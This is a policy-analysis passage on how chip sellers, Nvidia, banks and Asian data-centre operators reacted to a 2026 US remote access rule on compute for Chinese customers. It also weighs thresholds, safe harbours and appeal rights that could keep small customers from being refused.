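The remote access rule is the first large test of how firms in the compute business respond to a screening duty. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and within three weeks chip sellers, banks and data-centre operators had changed how they dealt with Chinese customers. Most of what outsiders know about these changes comes from press reports that rely on a few unnamed people.

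These reactions support premise 3, that screening duties give compute providers incentives like those of banks, only where they go further than the rule does. An exporter that stops shipping chips to Malaysia until it has a licence is obeying the law. A bank that asks a Malaysian borrower about that licence has no legal duty to ask, but the question is reasonable, because the borrower may be unable to repay if the chips never arrive. A seller that refuses a customer who needs no licence has gone beyond the rule. The main reactions divide as follows:

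| Reported in 2026 | Reaction | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | Nvidia limits the share of capacity that its cloud customers may rent to Chinese companies | Came before the rule; no law required it |
| 25 November | Lenders delay or review four loans worth $7.8 billion | Mostly a reasonable response |
| 25 November | Asian data centres look for American tenants | Reasonable response |
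| 26 November | Chip sellers refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies | Beyond the rule |
| 30 November | Nvidia asks neoclouds for lists of their customers | Reasonable response |
| 1 December | Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries | Mostly required until exporters have licences |

### Smuggled chips and the Megaspeed affair

Chip sellers already had reasons to be wary of Chinese customers. Nvidia's most advanced chips have kept reaching China despite US export restrictions. Earlier in 2026, US authorities charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

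Nanos and colleagues of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is roughly a million chips. They say at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026 is visible in public trade statistics alone. The gigawatt estimate also depends on private sources that outsiders cannot check, and the trade statistics mix AI servers with ordinary ones that China may freely buy. The size of the trade is uncertain, but the criminal charges and the trade figures both suggest it is large.

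In October, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 on the international market and about $2.8 million in China, according to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet citing the Financial Times. The price gap gave smugglers a clear motive, since they could make up to $2.2 million on one rack before expenses.

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia through the cloud generally broke no export rule. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Nvidia's Malaysian business, argues that the US government had chosen most of this system, and for good reasons. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate that capacity rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026. About two thirds of China's overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia.

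Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, is at the centre of suspicions that legal buyers in the region were also a route for smuggling. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether the company diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The Commerce Department was under pressure too. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported shortly before publication that the rule could help the department answer its critics. On 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry then had an agency tell data-centre operators not to host these seven entities, lease space to them or provide them with services. This government-ordered exclusion applies only to named companies that officials suspect of diversion.

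### Nvidia's limit on Chinese customers

Nvidia had begun to tighten its sales in Asia before the rule. It halved its list of authorised buyers there, according to HostZealot's *Nvidia Halves Its List of Authorized Buyers in Asia to Combat Smuggling*, a hosting company's blog post. The cut mainly affected young neoclouds, which had to pass much stricter vetting, including site inspections and a detailed review of end users, to regain their status. The post is weak evidence, but if it is right, Nvidia dropped many small firms first and assessed them afterwards, which is close to de-risking even if most of them eventually return.

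On 3 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its cloud customers to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia had never imposed such a limit. Five people told the newspaper that the limit applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff passed it on by word of mouth. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. A Singapore group complained that cloud companies would struggle to comply because there were too few non-Chinese customers outside the United States.

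Nvidia's limit applies to a share of business, whereas the later rule applies to an amount of compute, so a data centre can stay within either one while exceeding the other. A data centre with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, but this would be more than six times the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), or 758 H200s. A stand-alone data centre with 1,000 H200s could rent 600 to Chinese companies without a licence, but this would exceed Nvidia's limit.

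The licence duty cannot have directly caused the limit, which came more than two weeks before the rule took effect. Nvidia may have expected a rule of this kind, or hoped to make one unnecessary. It may equally have been reacting to the smuggling charges and the questions about Megaspeed. Nvidia's behaviour after 19 November is also hard to attribute to the rule, because a supplier in the middle of a scandal over Chinese buyers would probably have become stricter even if the government had changed nothing.

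### Sellers that accept no Chinese tenants

On 26 November CNBC reported that sellers of Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would not supply any chips if the neocloud rented any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit allowed nearly half of a neocloud's business to be Chinese. Stan's *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (2026) says that CNBC's report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC.

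This condition is the clearest case so far of firms going beyond the rule. A Shanghai startup that rents eight H200s uses 126,592 TPP, about 1 per cent of the rule's threshold. If the data centre has no other tenants from China or the other restricted countries, the rule permits the rental without a licence. The sellers' condition forbids it and treats the startup the same as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. This is both over-compliance and de-risking, since the rental is lawful and nobody has assessed the startup.

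Sellers probably prefer a promise of no Chinese tenants because it is much easier to write into a contract, and to explain to an official afterwards, than a promise to stay under the threshold. A seller deals with the neocloud and never meets its tenants. To be sure that the neocloud will stay under the threshold, the seller would need to know how many chips each Chinese tenant rents, whether the neocloud's sites count as linked, who rents through resellers, and how all of this might change after the sale. Not knowing is also legally risky because, according to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026), the rule presumes that an exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre will not or cannot disclose its ownership.

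But the condition adds to the neocloud's work. Under the rule, an operator with 10,000 H200s could skip ownership checks on the tenants of the last 500. If it has promised its supplier that it has no Chinese tenants, it has to check those tenants too. At eight chips per tenant, that means about sixty more ownership checks.

The sellers' condition also raises the loss an operator risks if it misjudges a tenant. A tenant renting eight idle H200s brings in about $189,000 a year after running costs, at the assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. If that tenant secretly belonged to a Chinese company, the operator would face almost no risk under the rule, because the tenant uses so little compute. Under the sellers' condition, the operator could lose its supply of chips. If that loss came to $250 million, as in the earlier example of the Malaysian startup, the operator would do better to refuse the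 tenant unless the chance of such a mistake were below about 1 in 1,300. High thresholds were the best reason to expect less de-risking in compute than in banking, and the sellers' condition removes that protection.

Refusals can thus pass down the supply chain, much as correspondent banks pushed smaller banks to drop remittance firms. BIS can punish the seller, so the seller sets a condition for the neocloud. The neocloud cannot grow without new chips, so it turns away Chinese tenants and may require its resellers to do the same. A reseller then refuses the startup in Shanghai, though it has no objection to the startup and may not know why the condition exists. If the neocloud asked BIS and learned that serving the startup was legal, this would not help unless the seller also dropped its condition.

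It is also unclear which companies the sellers mean by "Chinese companies". A seller might use the rule's headquarters test, or it might object to a Singapore company with Chinese founders or a Malaysian startup in which a Shanghai fund owns 30 per cent. A neocloud that cannot risk guessing wrong will probably choose the broadest reading.

Nvidia itself reportedly chose a more selective method. Relaying The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that a neocloud must now give Nvidia a list of its customers and the capacity each one wants before it gets chips. With the list, Nvidia could tell a neocloud that rents thirty chips to a Chinese laboratory from one that rents thousands to ByteDance. This fits the "robust due diligence" that BIS asks for. But Nvidia can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule,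 which suggests that the lists partly serve to ration scarce chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

### The case for a blanket refusal

A seller could cite the evidence of diversion to defend a complete ban. If a rack is worth more than four times as much in China as elsewhere, dishonest buyers will spend money on convincing paperwork. A neocloud that openly serves a few small Chinese tenants also has staff, contracts and network links through which a larger customer could gain access. A seller that has read about Megaspeed and the Super Micro charges may reasonably doubt that it can tell honest buyers from dishonest ones with a customer questionnaire.

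The threshold also leaves a loophole that a cautious seller might want to close. It applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected data centres without any of the operators needing a licence. The company would then have 7,000 chips, more than nine times the threshold. A seller that supplied several of those operators would have broken no rule, but it could expect hard questions from Congress and perhaps a stricter rule the following year.

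The timing also helps the sellers' case, because BIS had not yet explained how it would count small tenants or how much checking it would consider enough. A seller that pauses all Chinese business for a few months gives up some sales to avoid a penalty it cannot estimate. The pause costs the seller less if other buyers are waiting for the same chips.

These are good reasons for a short pause and for close attention to large or secretive tenants, but weaker reasons for a standing ban on a laboratory that openly rents eight chips. Such a laboratory gains very little of military value, and BIS chose a threshold that exempts it. A seller worried about hidden accumulation could cap Chinese use at, say, 100 H200s per data centre and ask for regular usage figures, which a neocloud already has from its billing. The ban's main advantage over such a cap is that it saves the seller work, but it also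 denies small tenants access to the chips.

### The pause in shipments to Southeast Asia

The rule's separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil had a more direct effect. A senior industry insider told Yicai on 28 November that Nvidia had notified partners, including Dell and Supermicro, that it would temporarily suspend server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries (Yicai Global, *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, 1 December). Yicai relied on a single unnamed source, but Nanos and colleagues cite a similar report from the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, along with reports that Dell and Supermicro had told customers in Southeast Asia that they could not ship servers already on order.

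Most of this pause is compliance. An exporter that needs a licence must wait until it has one, whoever the buyer is. The pause would go beyond what the rule requires if it included buyers with American headquarters, who are exempt from this requirement, but it is unclear from the accounts whether it did.

Even so, the pause affects customers with no connection to China. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of live data-centre capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants, or 63 per cent if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Either way, much of the region's capacity serves other customers, and its operators also have to wait for new chips. The government has accepted this harm in order to prevent diversion, so the harm matters for judging the rule but is not evidence of de-risking.

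### Lenders

Banks entered the story because data centres borrow heavily to buy chips. On 25 November Bloomberg reported that lenders had slowed or paused financing for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Four loans together came to about $7.8 billion. Faisal describes three of them, and the Chinese financial site 中财网's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) adds a loan in Thailand:

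| Borrower | Loan | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance and others in Malaysia | $6.6 billion | Some lenders held off to make further checks |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that gets business from ByteDance | $480 million | Several banks were reassessing the loan |
| Digital Halo, which serves Alibaba and others in Malaysia | $372 million | One bank decided not to take part |
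| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

The Bridge loan makes up about 85 per cent of the total, so the total mostly reflects hesitation over one borrower. None of the four loans was reported cancelled. Lenders had begun to act before the rule took effect. By 18 November Citigroup and JPMorgan had added an export-control clause to the loan for Bridge, a former supplier of Megaspeed, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). The clause makes Bridge responsible for complying with US export controls and could let the lenders declare a default if it does not comply.

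These lenders mostly followed the risk-based approach. They looked at individual borrowers, asked about their tenants and adjusted the terms. Katten, a law firm, told clients that the main risk lay in a data centre's mix of customers rather than its location, and advised them to write export-control checks into loan documents. A lender that declines to finance Digital Halo after learning how much of its income comes from Alibaba is judging that borrower individually. Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's largest banks also began reviewing all their data-centre clients, which is different from refusing to serve them all.

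Loans to companies without Chinese tenants stalled too. In September the Indonesian neocloud Zankore, a project of the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, Nokia and Nvidia, signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion. Under the November rule Zankore needs a licence even if all its tenants are Indonesian, so its lenders asked whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia and what would happen if the United States delayed, denied or withdrew a licence. Efforts to bring in more lenders stalled, and Zankore had yet to draw any of the money, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026). An Indonesian startup that hoped to rent from Zankore in 2027 may now have to wait or look abroad.

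Lenders also questioned PaleBlueDot, a Californian neocloud that wants about $600 million for a site in South Korea to serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. South Korea is not among the five countries, so whether the rule covers the deal depends on how much compute Xiaohongshu would use and possibly on the exemption for recommender systems. It is reasonable for lenders to ask about this before committing the money.

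Lenders' conditions could eventually affect small tenants. Manoj Purush, a Singapore-based partner at the law firm Reed Smith, expects lenders to ask for proof of a licence before borrowers may draw funds for chips. Data-centre operators may then ask customers to identify who will use the capacity, report changes of ownership and help with licence applications. A large company has lawyers to handle these requests, but an operator may pass over a four-person startup for a tenant whose paperwork the bank has already seen. Operators have reason to be careful, since one that loses a major customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest.

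Banks are still far from abandoning the region. Bankers and analysts told Reuters that lending to the right borrowers could remain very profitable. Companies in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between the start of 2026 and 2 December, 45 per cent more than in 2025, but nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the total does not show how lending will develop under it. Singapore bankers expected loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings thought lenders would stay cautious even if the government reversed the rule immediately.

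SemiAnalysis published a broader count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short news summary. The count is hard to interpret because it combines contracts that start a few months late with contracts that never start, and it may include some of the loans in Bloomberg's report. It would also include large Chinese rentals that the rule was meant to stop, so it does not measure over-compliance.

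### Empty data centres and cheaper chips

As Chinese demand became harder to serve, operators looked for other tenants. Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026) quoted the head of the compute marketplace Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". Thousands of B300 chips came up for sale, many of them originally intended for data centres serving Chinese companies. By 26 November, B300 rental prices had fallen about 7 per cent in a month. At the end of the month, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, weeks after The Information, which published it, had reported that resellers were struggling to find enough capacity.

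The rule probably explains some of the fall in prices, but not necessarily all of it. The month to 26 November included about three weeks before the rule took effect, when Nvidia's limit and fears about future restrictions may have weakened demand, or new data centres may have opened.

Idle chips help small customers without Chinese owners, because an operator with no waiting list gains far more from accepting them. An operator in Johor that has lost a large Chinese tenant therefore has a much stronger reason to spend an hour checking a startup from Kuala Lumpur. A rule that shuts out some customers can thus make providers keener to serve others. Bank de-risking did not have this effect, because banks have no fixed number of accounts to fill.

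This benefit is limited because replacing a tenant that rented 5,000 chips would take more than 160 startups renting thirty each, so operators look for large American tenants first. The benefit may also be temporary. An unnamed source who had managed a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". If so, the region's startups would have fewer chips to rent in a few years, even though prices fell at first.

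### Small customers in the first weeks

Nearly all the tenants that the press named in these weeks were large companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaohongshu. The government wanted to make it harder for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to rent chips abroad, so their difficulties are mostly what the rule was meant to cause. They are little evidence that screening will shut out legitimate startups and researchers.

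Smaller Chinese AI laboratories are more relevant. On 12 November Reuters reported that Chinese companies were rushing to reserve capacity abroad before Washington could tighten its rules. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), some smaller laboratories were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia, and the Reuters story relied on three unnamed people. A laboratory that needs 100 H200s could still rent them legally at a data centre with few other Chinese tenants. But if every seller insists on the condition CNBC described, the laboratory can rent only from an operator that does not need new chips from those sellers. The large clouds may be an exception, since CNBC's report concerned neoclouds. If the condition also applies to neoclouds in the United States, it closes much of the American market to these laboratories,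 even though the rule does not apply there.

The public comment period ends on 19 January, after which BIS may explain whether it expects checks on the smallest tenants. Garcia Herrero notes that a trade truce between the United States and China runs out on 10 January, so politics could change the rule before BIS clarifies it. If sellers relax their condition once they know how BIS counts small tenants, they were probably refusing small customers mainly because the rule was vague. If they go on refusing eight-chip customers under a clear rule, the more likely reasons are the cost of checking and the fear of another Megaspeed, and better guidance alone would not persuade sellers to take those customers back.

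## Writing the duty so that small customers are not refused

A provider loses money on an honest customer when the margin *r* is smaller than the cost of checks *c* plus the expected penalty *pL*. Governments have little influence over *r*, so a safeguard for small customers has to lower *c*, *p* or *L*. The reduction will usually also apply to someone who only pretends to be a small customer, so most safeguards weaken security somewhat.

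### Telling firms not to refuse whole classes

The simplest safeguard is for officials to announce that they do not want firms to refuse whole classes of customers. FATF did so in October 2014, apparently with little effect. Correspondent banks were still withdrawing six years later, and GAO's survey found many US banks closing money transmitters' accounts between 2014 and 2016. Banks might have withdrawn faster without the statement, but the profit formula gives little reason to think so, because the statement changed neither *c* nor *L*. Banks faced no penalty for ignoring it, but they could be fined heavily for serving the wrong customers, as BNP Paribas's record fine had shown four months earlier.

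FATF's February 2025 revision, which favours simplified checks where the risk is lower, is more promising because it changes what countries should write into their own rules. This can lower *c* if national regulators follow. In the United States, FinCEN issued an order in February 2026 that, according to ABA Banking Journal, narrowed when banks must collect information on beneficial owners. There is no good evidence yet on whether banks have taken customers back.

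BIS could announce that it does not want data centres to refuse tenants with eight or thirty chips. That would probably achieve as little as FATF's statement did, though a chip seller could quote it in its own defence. GitHub reopened its services to Iranians only after the US government gave it a licence, which lowered *p* directly.

### Size thresholds

A threshold removes both *c* and *pL* for customers below it, as long as nobody has to check that they are below it. The two-person American startup that wants eight chips is worth $520 to a full data centre, and a $500 check uses up nearly all of that. Without the check, the operator would gain from accepting the startup at any margin above zero.

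The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 comes closer to a precedent for exempting small customers than anything in banking, because banks must identify even their smallest customers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that an exception let a single recipient get chips with up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H200s. PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, an online summary, adds that the limit covered shipments from all exporters together, that the recipient had to certify its eligibility before shipment, and that sales through distributors did not qualify.

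These conditions would have made it harder to split an order, but no exporter could have seen what the others had shipped, so exporters would have had to rely on the recipient to be honest about the total. Excluding distributors would also have hurt honest buyers too small to buy directly from a large seller. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so nobody knows how well the exception would have worked.

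Under the remote access rule, a Chinese-owned startup with thirty chips may fall under or over the threshold depending on the data centre's other tenants. BIS could fix this by leaving tenants with fewer than 50 H200s out of the total, but a Chinese company could then set up twenty subsidiaries, each renting 49 chips in the same building, and have 980 chips that BIS doesn't count. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites as key issues for public comments, so BIS may well receive such proposals by 19 January.

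A threshold does not stop other parties from setting stricter terms, as some chip sellers reportedly did when they ruled out all Chinese tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot easily force them to sell, but it could state that small Chinese tenants are not in themselves a warning sign, which would lower *p* for the seller. Governments that host data centres may also discourage tenants whom the rule permits, because BIS warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

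### One training run split across five providers

Egan and Heim warn that AI developers could split computing jobs to stay below a threshold, as bank customers did with cash. Suppose a rule requires full checks on anyone who uses more than 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the level they suggested. A developer with a hidden Chinese owner wants 3,200 H200s for 90 days, which could perform at most about 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If the developer rented them all from one provider, at that rate the provider would get these warnings after about 37 and 59 days, and would have to complete its checks or cut the developer off after 73.

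The developer instead sets up five companies in different countries, and each rents 640 chips from a different provider for about $4.1 million. Each company reaches only 25 per cent of the threshold, so no provider gets a warning. If the data centres are unconnected and have no other Chinese tenants, they also stay below the remote access threshold of 758 H200s.

Splitting a training run across sites makes it slower. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster, since chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters, each training step takes 10 seconds, and the sites have connections of 10 gigabits per second. Sending 200 gigabytes of updates would take 160 seconds. If the sites exchanged updates after every step, they would spend 94 per cent of their time waiting. But some training methods exchange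 updates only every few hundred steps. With one exchange per 500 steps, the sites would wait about 3 per cent of the time, though the resulting model might be somewhat worse. A company that only wants to run a finished model can avoid the problem by putting a copy at each site.

No provider can detect the split alone. Egan and Heim expect providers to look for a single customer behind several accounts, but here each provider has only one. The five providers would have to compare customer lists, and US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Egan and Heim therefore recommend official guidance on what providers may share. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest.

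Comparing company names would find nothing, because the five companies have different names. The providers could match the companies only if each provider had recorded the same owner, for example by passport number. They could then add up the five shares and find that the owner had reached 123 per cent of the threshold. But they would have to ask customers far below the threshold who owns them, which is much of the work that the threshold was supposed to save. Even then, the developer could defeat the comparison by paying five different people to pose as the owners.

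As a compromise, providers could start recording customers' owners at a lower limit, without investigating them further. If this limit were 5 per cent of the threshold, the developer would need 25 companies with 128 chips each to stay below it, each with its own directors, bank account and plausible story. The Iranian student who wants thirty chips for a week would use less than 0.1 per cent and would not have to answer the ownership question. The Malaysian startup, at about 10 per cent, would have to name its owners but not undergo the full checks. The limit would affect few customers if Egan and Heim are right that most use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

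### What a small provider has to know

The remote access rule refers to "knowledge" and "robust due diligence". To be sure it has complied, a small provider needs to know which documents prove where a tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and how often it must ask again. If a fund in Shanghai owns 10 per cent of the tenant, the provider needs to know whether it must investigate the fund or just note it in the file. It also needs to know whether officials could still decide that it should have known better if a tenant supplies an extract from an official company register and nothing contradicts it.

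Clear answers would lower both *c* and *p*. In the Iranian student's case, the uncertainty comes from sanctions law, so the Treasury would have to provide the answers. If it published a list of documents that prove residence outside Iran, a $1,000 check could replace the $15,000 legal opinion. An operator with idle chips would then expect to earn $11,600 from the student instead of losing $2,400.

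Even in banking, regulators still have to explain what their rules mean. According to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), banks must verify beneficial owners "to the extent reasonable and practicable". FinCEN first published some of these answers in 2016 and was still updating them in May 2026. It has also proposed identity checks for companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, and the proposal would let each issuer adapt its programme to its size and business (FinCEN, 2026). In November, PYMNTS's *Bessent Says Proposed FinCEN Rule Cuts Bank Red Tape to Fight Crime* (2026) reported that FinCEN was inviting comments on another proposal, on customer due diligence.

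Flexible wording lets a small firm do less, but the firm cannot be sure an examiner will agree with its judgment. A fixed test is easier to follow but also easier to evade. Five allied investors, for example, can each own 20 per cent of a company and stay below FinCEN's 25 per cent ownership threshold. FinCEN's definition therefore also covers anyone with substantial control of the company, and a bank has to use its judgment to decide who that is.

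The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written detailed instructions for other companies. Its January 2025 rule for chip factories and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, responded to public requests for more due diligence procedures. If a chip's designer is not approved or authorised, the factory must presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres, unless it can show otherwise in one of the ways the rules allow.

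A rule for data centres could use the opposite presumption for small tenants, letting an operator assume that a tenant with fewer than 50 H200s is acceptable unless the operator notices a warning sign on a published list. Clear rules can still be strict. In November 2026 BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for chip designers in some countries.

Providers may also have to wait for guidance. In *Mind the Gap*, published by the think tank CSIS, Powers (2026) writes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. More enforcement without more explanation would give providers further reason to refuse customers they are unsure about.

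### Safe harbours and exemptions

A safe harbour protects a provider from penalty if it has carried out specified checks, so it mainly lowers *p*. In the example of the Malaysian startup, there was a 5 per cent chance of a hidden Chinese parent and, if there was one, a 20 per cent chance that officials would find out and blame the operator. If a safe harbour cut the 20 per cent to 1 per cent, the expected penalty for an operator that feared a $250 million loss would fall from $2.5 million to $125,000. An operator with idle chips should then accept the startup, but the $20,000 cost of the check would still be reason enough to refuse if the data centre were full.

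Banks have little protection of this kind. Their best-known safe harbour protects them from lawsuits for reporting a customer, but not from penalties for serving a criminal. In 2020 Congress also protected banks that keep an account open at the written request of a law-enforcement agency, which may want to trace the money. A bank can have firmer legal protection when it serves a suspect at an agency's request than when it serves a remittance shop that has passed all the bank's checks.

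The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would instead have lowered *c* by exempting cloud companies with good abuse-prevention programmes from the duty to check identities. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, when the department asked for early comments in 2021, many respondents hoped an exemption would let them avoid compliance costs, while others opposed any exemption because they thought it would undermine the effort against foreign hackers.

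Large providers would have gained most from the exemption. At the department's estimate of $39 per check, a provider with 100,000 foreign customers would have saved $3.9 million, while a reseller with 40 would have saved $1,560, probably less than the cost of applying. But a large American provider could have applied on behalf of its foreign resellers.

The security objection to safe harbours is serious. A front company can learn from a published list of checks exactly which documents to prepare, and a provider that has completed the list has little reason to look further. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are fronts and the listed checks catch 40 of them. The provider then accepts the other ten along with the 950 honest applicants. For a bank this could be a disaster, but a compute rule could limit the damage by restricting the safe harbour to tenants with at most thirty H200s. The ten fronts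 would then have no more than 300 chips between them, well below the remote access threshold.

Some commenters in 2021 argued that malicious hackers were skilled enough to evade identity checks. If so, relaxing the checks for small customers would help those hackers little, but it could let in less capable offenders whom a simple check would have stopped.

### Checking once for several providers

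If five providers each spend $20,000 investigating the Malaysian startup's owners, they spend $100,000 to learn the same facts. Sharing one investigation would cost each of them $4,000, slightly less than the $4,150 that the startup is worth to a provider whose data centre is full. Even that provider might then accept the startup, if the expected penalty was close to zero.

Banks already share some of this work. Since 2014 SWIFT has run a registry where a bank can file its ownership papers and other documents once for all its correspondents. Correspondents still kept withdrawing, perhaps because gathering documents was only part of the cost, or because the registry did not protect them from penalties if a respondent turned out to be laundering money.

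Governments can also make identity checks cheaper. In September 2026, US bank regulators explained how banks may use verifiable digital credentials, such as a driving licence on a phone, according to *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The issuer signs the credential digitally and ties it to a device, and the holder unlocks it with a PIN, face or fingerprint.

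FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* confirms that banks may accept government-issued credentials but do not have to. If a private company issued the credential, the bank must make sure the company authenticates people as strictly as the bank would. The new option may therefore save small banks little. PYMNTS's *FinCEN Clears Path for Digital IDs in Bank Customer Verification, With Caveats* (2026) cites an analysis that digital credentials could place new demands on institutions. The Treasury has said it will explore grants for digital identity tools, especially for small businesses and state authorities, according to Biometric Update's *US Treasury’s crypto playbook puts digital identity at the center*.

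Compute providers often find ownership harder to check than identity. A digital driving licence can prove who a founder is, but not who owns the company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US reporting requirement would reveal the people behind shell companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States from it. A digital credential that proved residence in Germany would help the Iranian student, because US sanctions depend mostly on where a person lives.

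When five providers rely on one shared investigation, they also share its mistakes. A front company that deceives the investigators gains access to all five, and an honest startup that they wrongly reject may lose access to all five.

### Steps short of refusal

A provider with doubts about a customer can limit how many chips the customer rents, as in the Malaysian startup's case, ask for more information, or report the customer and keep serving it. It might also start an unknown company on eight chips and raise the limit after three months of ordinary use. A rule could encourage these steps by counting them as due diligence.

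Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones only for those at the threshold. A customer whose funding is unclear might have to explain it or lose access. They want regulators to coach providers as well as punish deliberate violations. Coaching could lower *L* for honest mistakes. If the operator expected to lose $5 million after such a mistake instead of its $250 million chip supply, the expected penalty for serving the Malaysian startup would fall from $2.5 million to $50,000.

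Many banks close an account after two or three reports, so reporting a customer often only postpones the refusal. A compute rule could reduce this risk by stating that a provider may keep serving a customer it has reported, and by protecting the provider from lawsuits over the report. It should also set a minimum amount of compute for reporting. If providers reported every doubtful customer with eight chips, officials would struggle to pick out the important cases, as they do in Takáts's model of bank reporting.

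Patient evaders can exploit gradual limits. A front company can behave well for three months to qualify for more chips, and a group with twenty fronts can sign them all up on the same day. A provider that discovers the deception can cut off access to the chips immediately, but the group keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded.

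## Protection for customers who are refused

Even a well-written screening duty will leave some honest customers without service. In the profit formula, refusing them costs the firm nothing. Most protections for refused customers attach a cost to refusal, *k*, which may consist of paperwork, complaints or fines. The firm then serves the customer if

*r* − *c* − *pL* > −*k*.

If a full data centre would lose $180 by paying for a $700 check and serving the two-person American startup, a *k* of $200 is enough to make it accept the startup. For the Malaysian startup, whose operator fears losing its chip supply, *k* would have to exceed about $1 million even with idle chips. Such protections therefore work best for customers the firm was almost willing to serve.

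### Reasons, notice and appeal

Britain recently strengthened the rights of customers whose bank closes their account. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require a bank to give 90 days' notice before it ends an open-ended contract, up from two months. The bank must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. It must also tell the customer how to complain and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

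Before the rules changed, banks had no general duty to explain why they were closing an account, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025). HM Treasury expects the new rules to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years. They apply only to contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026, so there is almost no evidence yet of how they work in practice.

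The exceptions are wide. A bank need not give notice if it cannot complete its customer checks, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime. HM Treasury first proposed a stricter test of reasonable belief, but relaxed it after financial firms objected. The coffee importer with unexplained payments might therefore get no notice. A remittance shop with a clean record should get notice and an explanation, but the rules don't require a good reason, so the bank may simply write that such shops cost too much to check.

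The rules also do little for new applicants. A bank that refuses a consumer a basic account must tell them how to complain, but the rules give no protection to a company applying for an ordinary business account. Larger businesses can agree to give up their rights under the rules, but charities and very small firms cannot. A similar provision for compute would stop a provider from using its standard terms to remove a four-person startup's protection.

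#### Secrecy about suspicions

Banks often cannot tell customers the real reason for refusing them. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, points out in its *Opinion of the European Banking Authority on 'de-risking'* (2022) that a customer's right to an explanation can conflict with the ban on "tipping off", which means warning customers that a bank has reported them. A money launderer who is warned can move the money before the police act.

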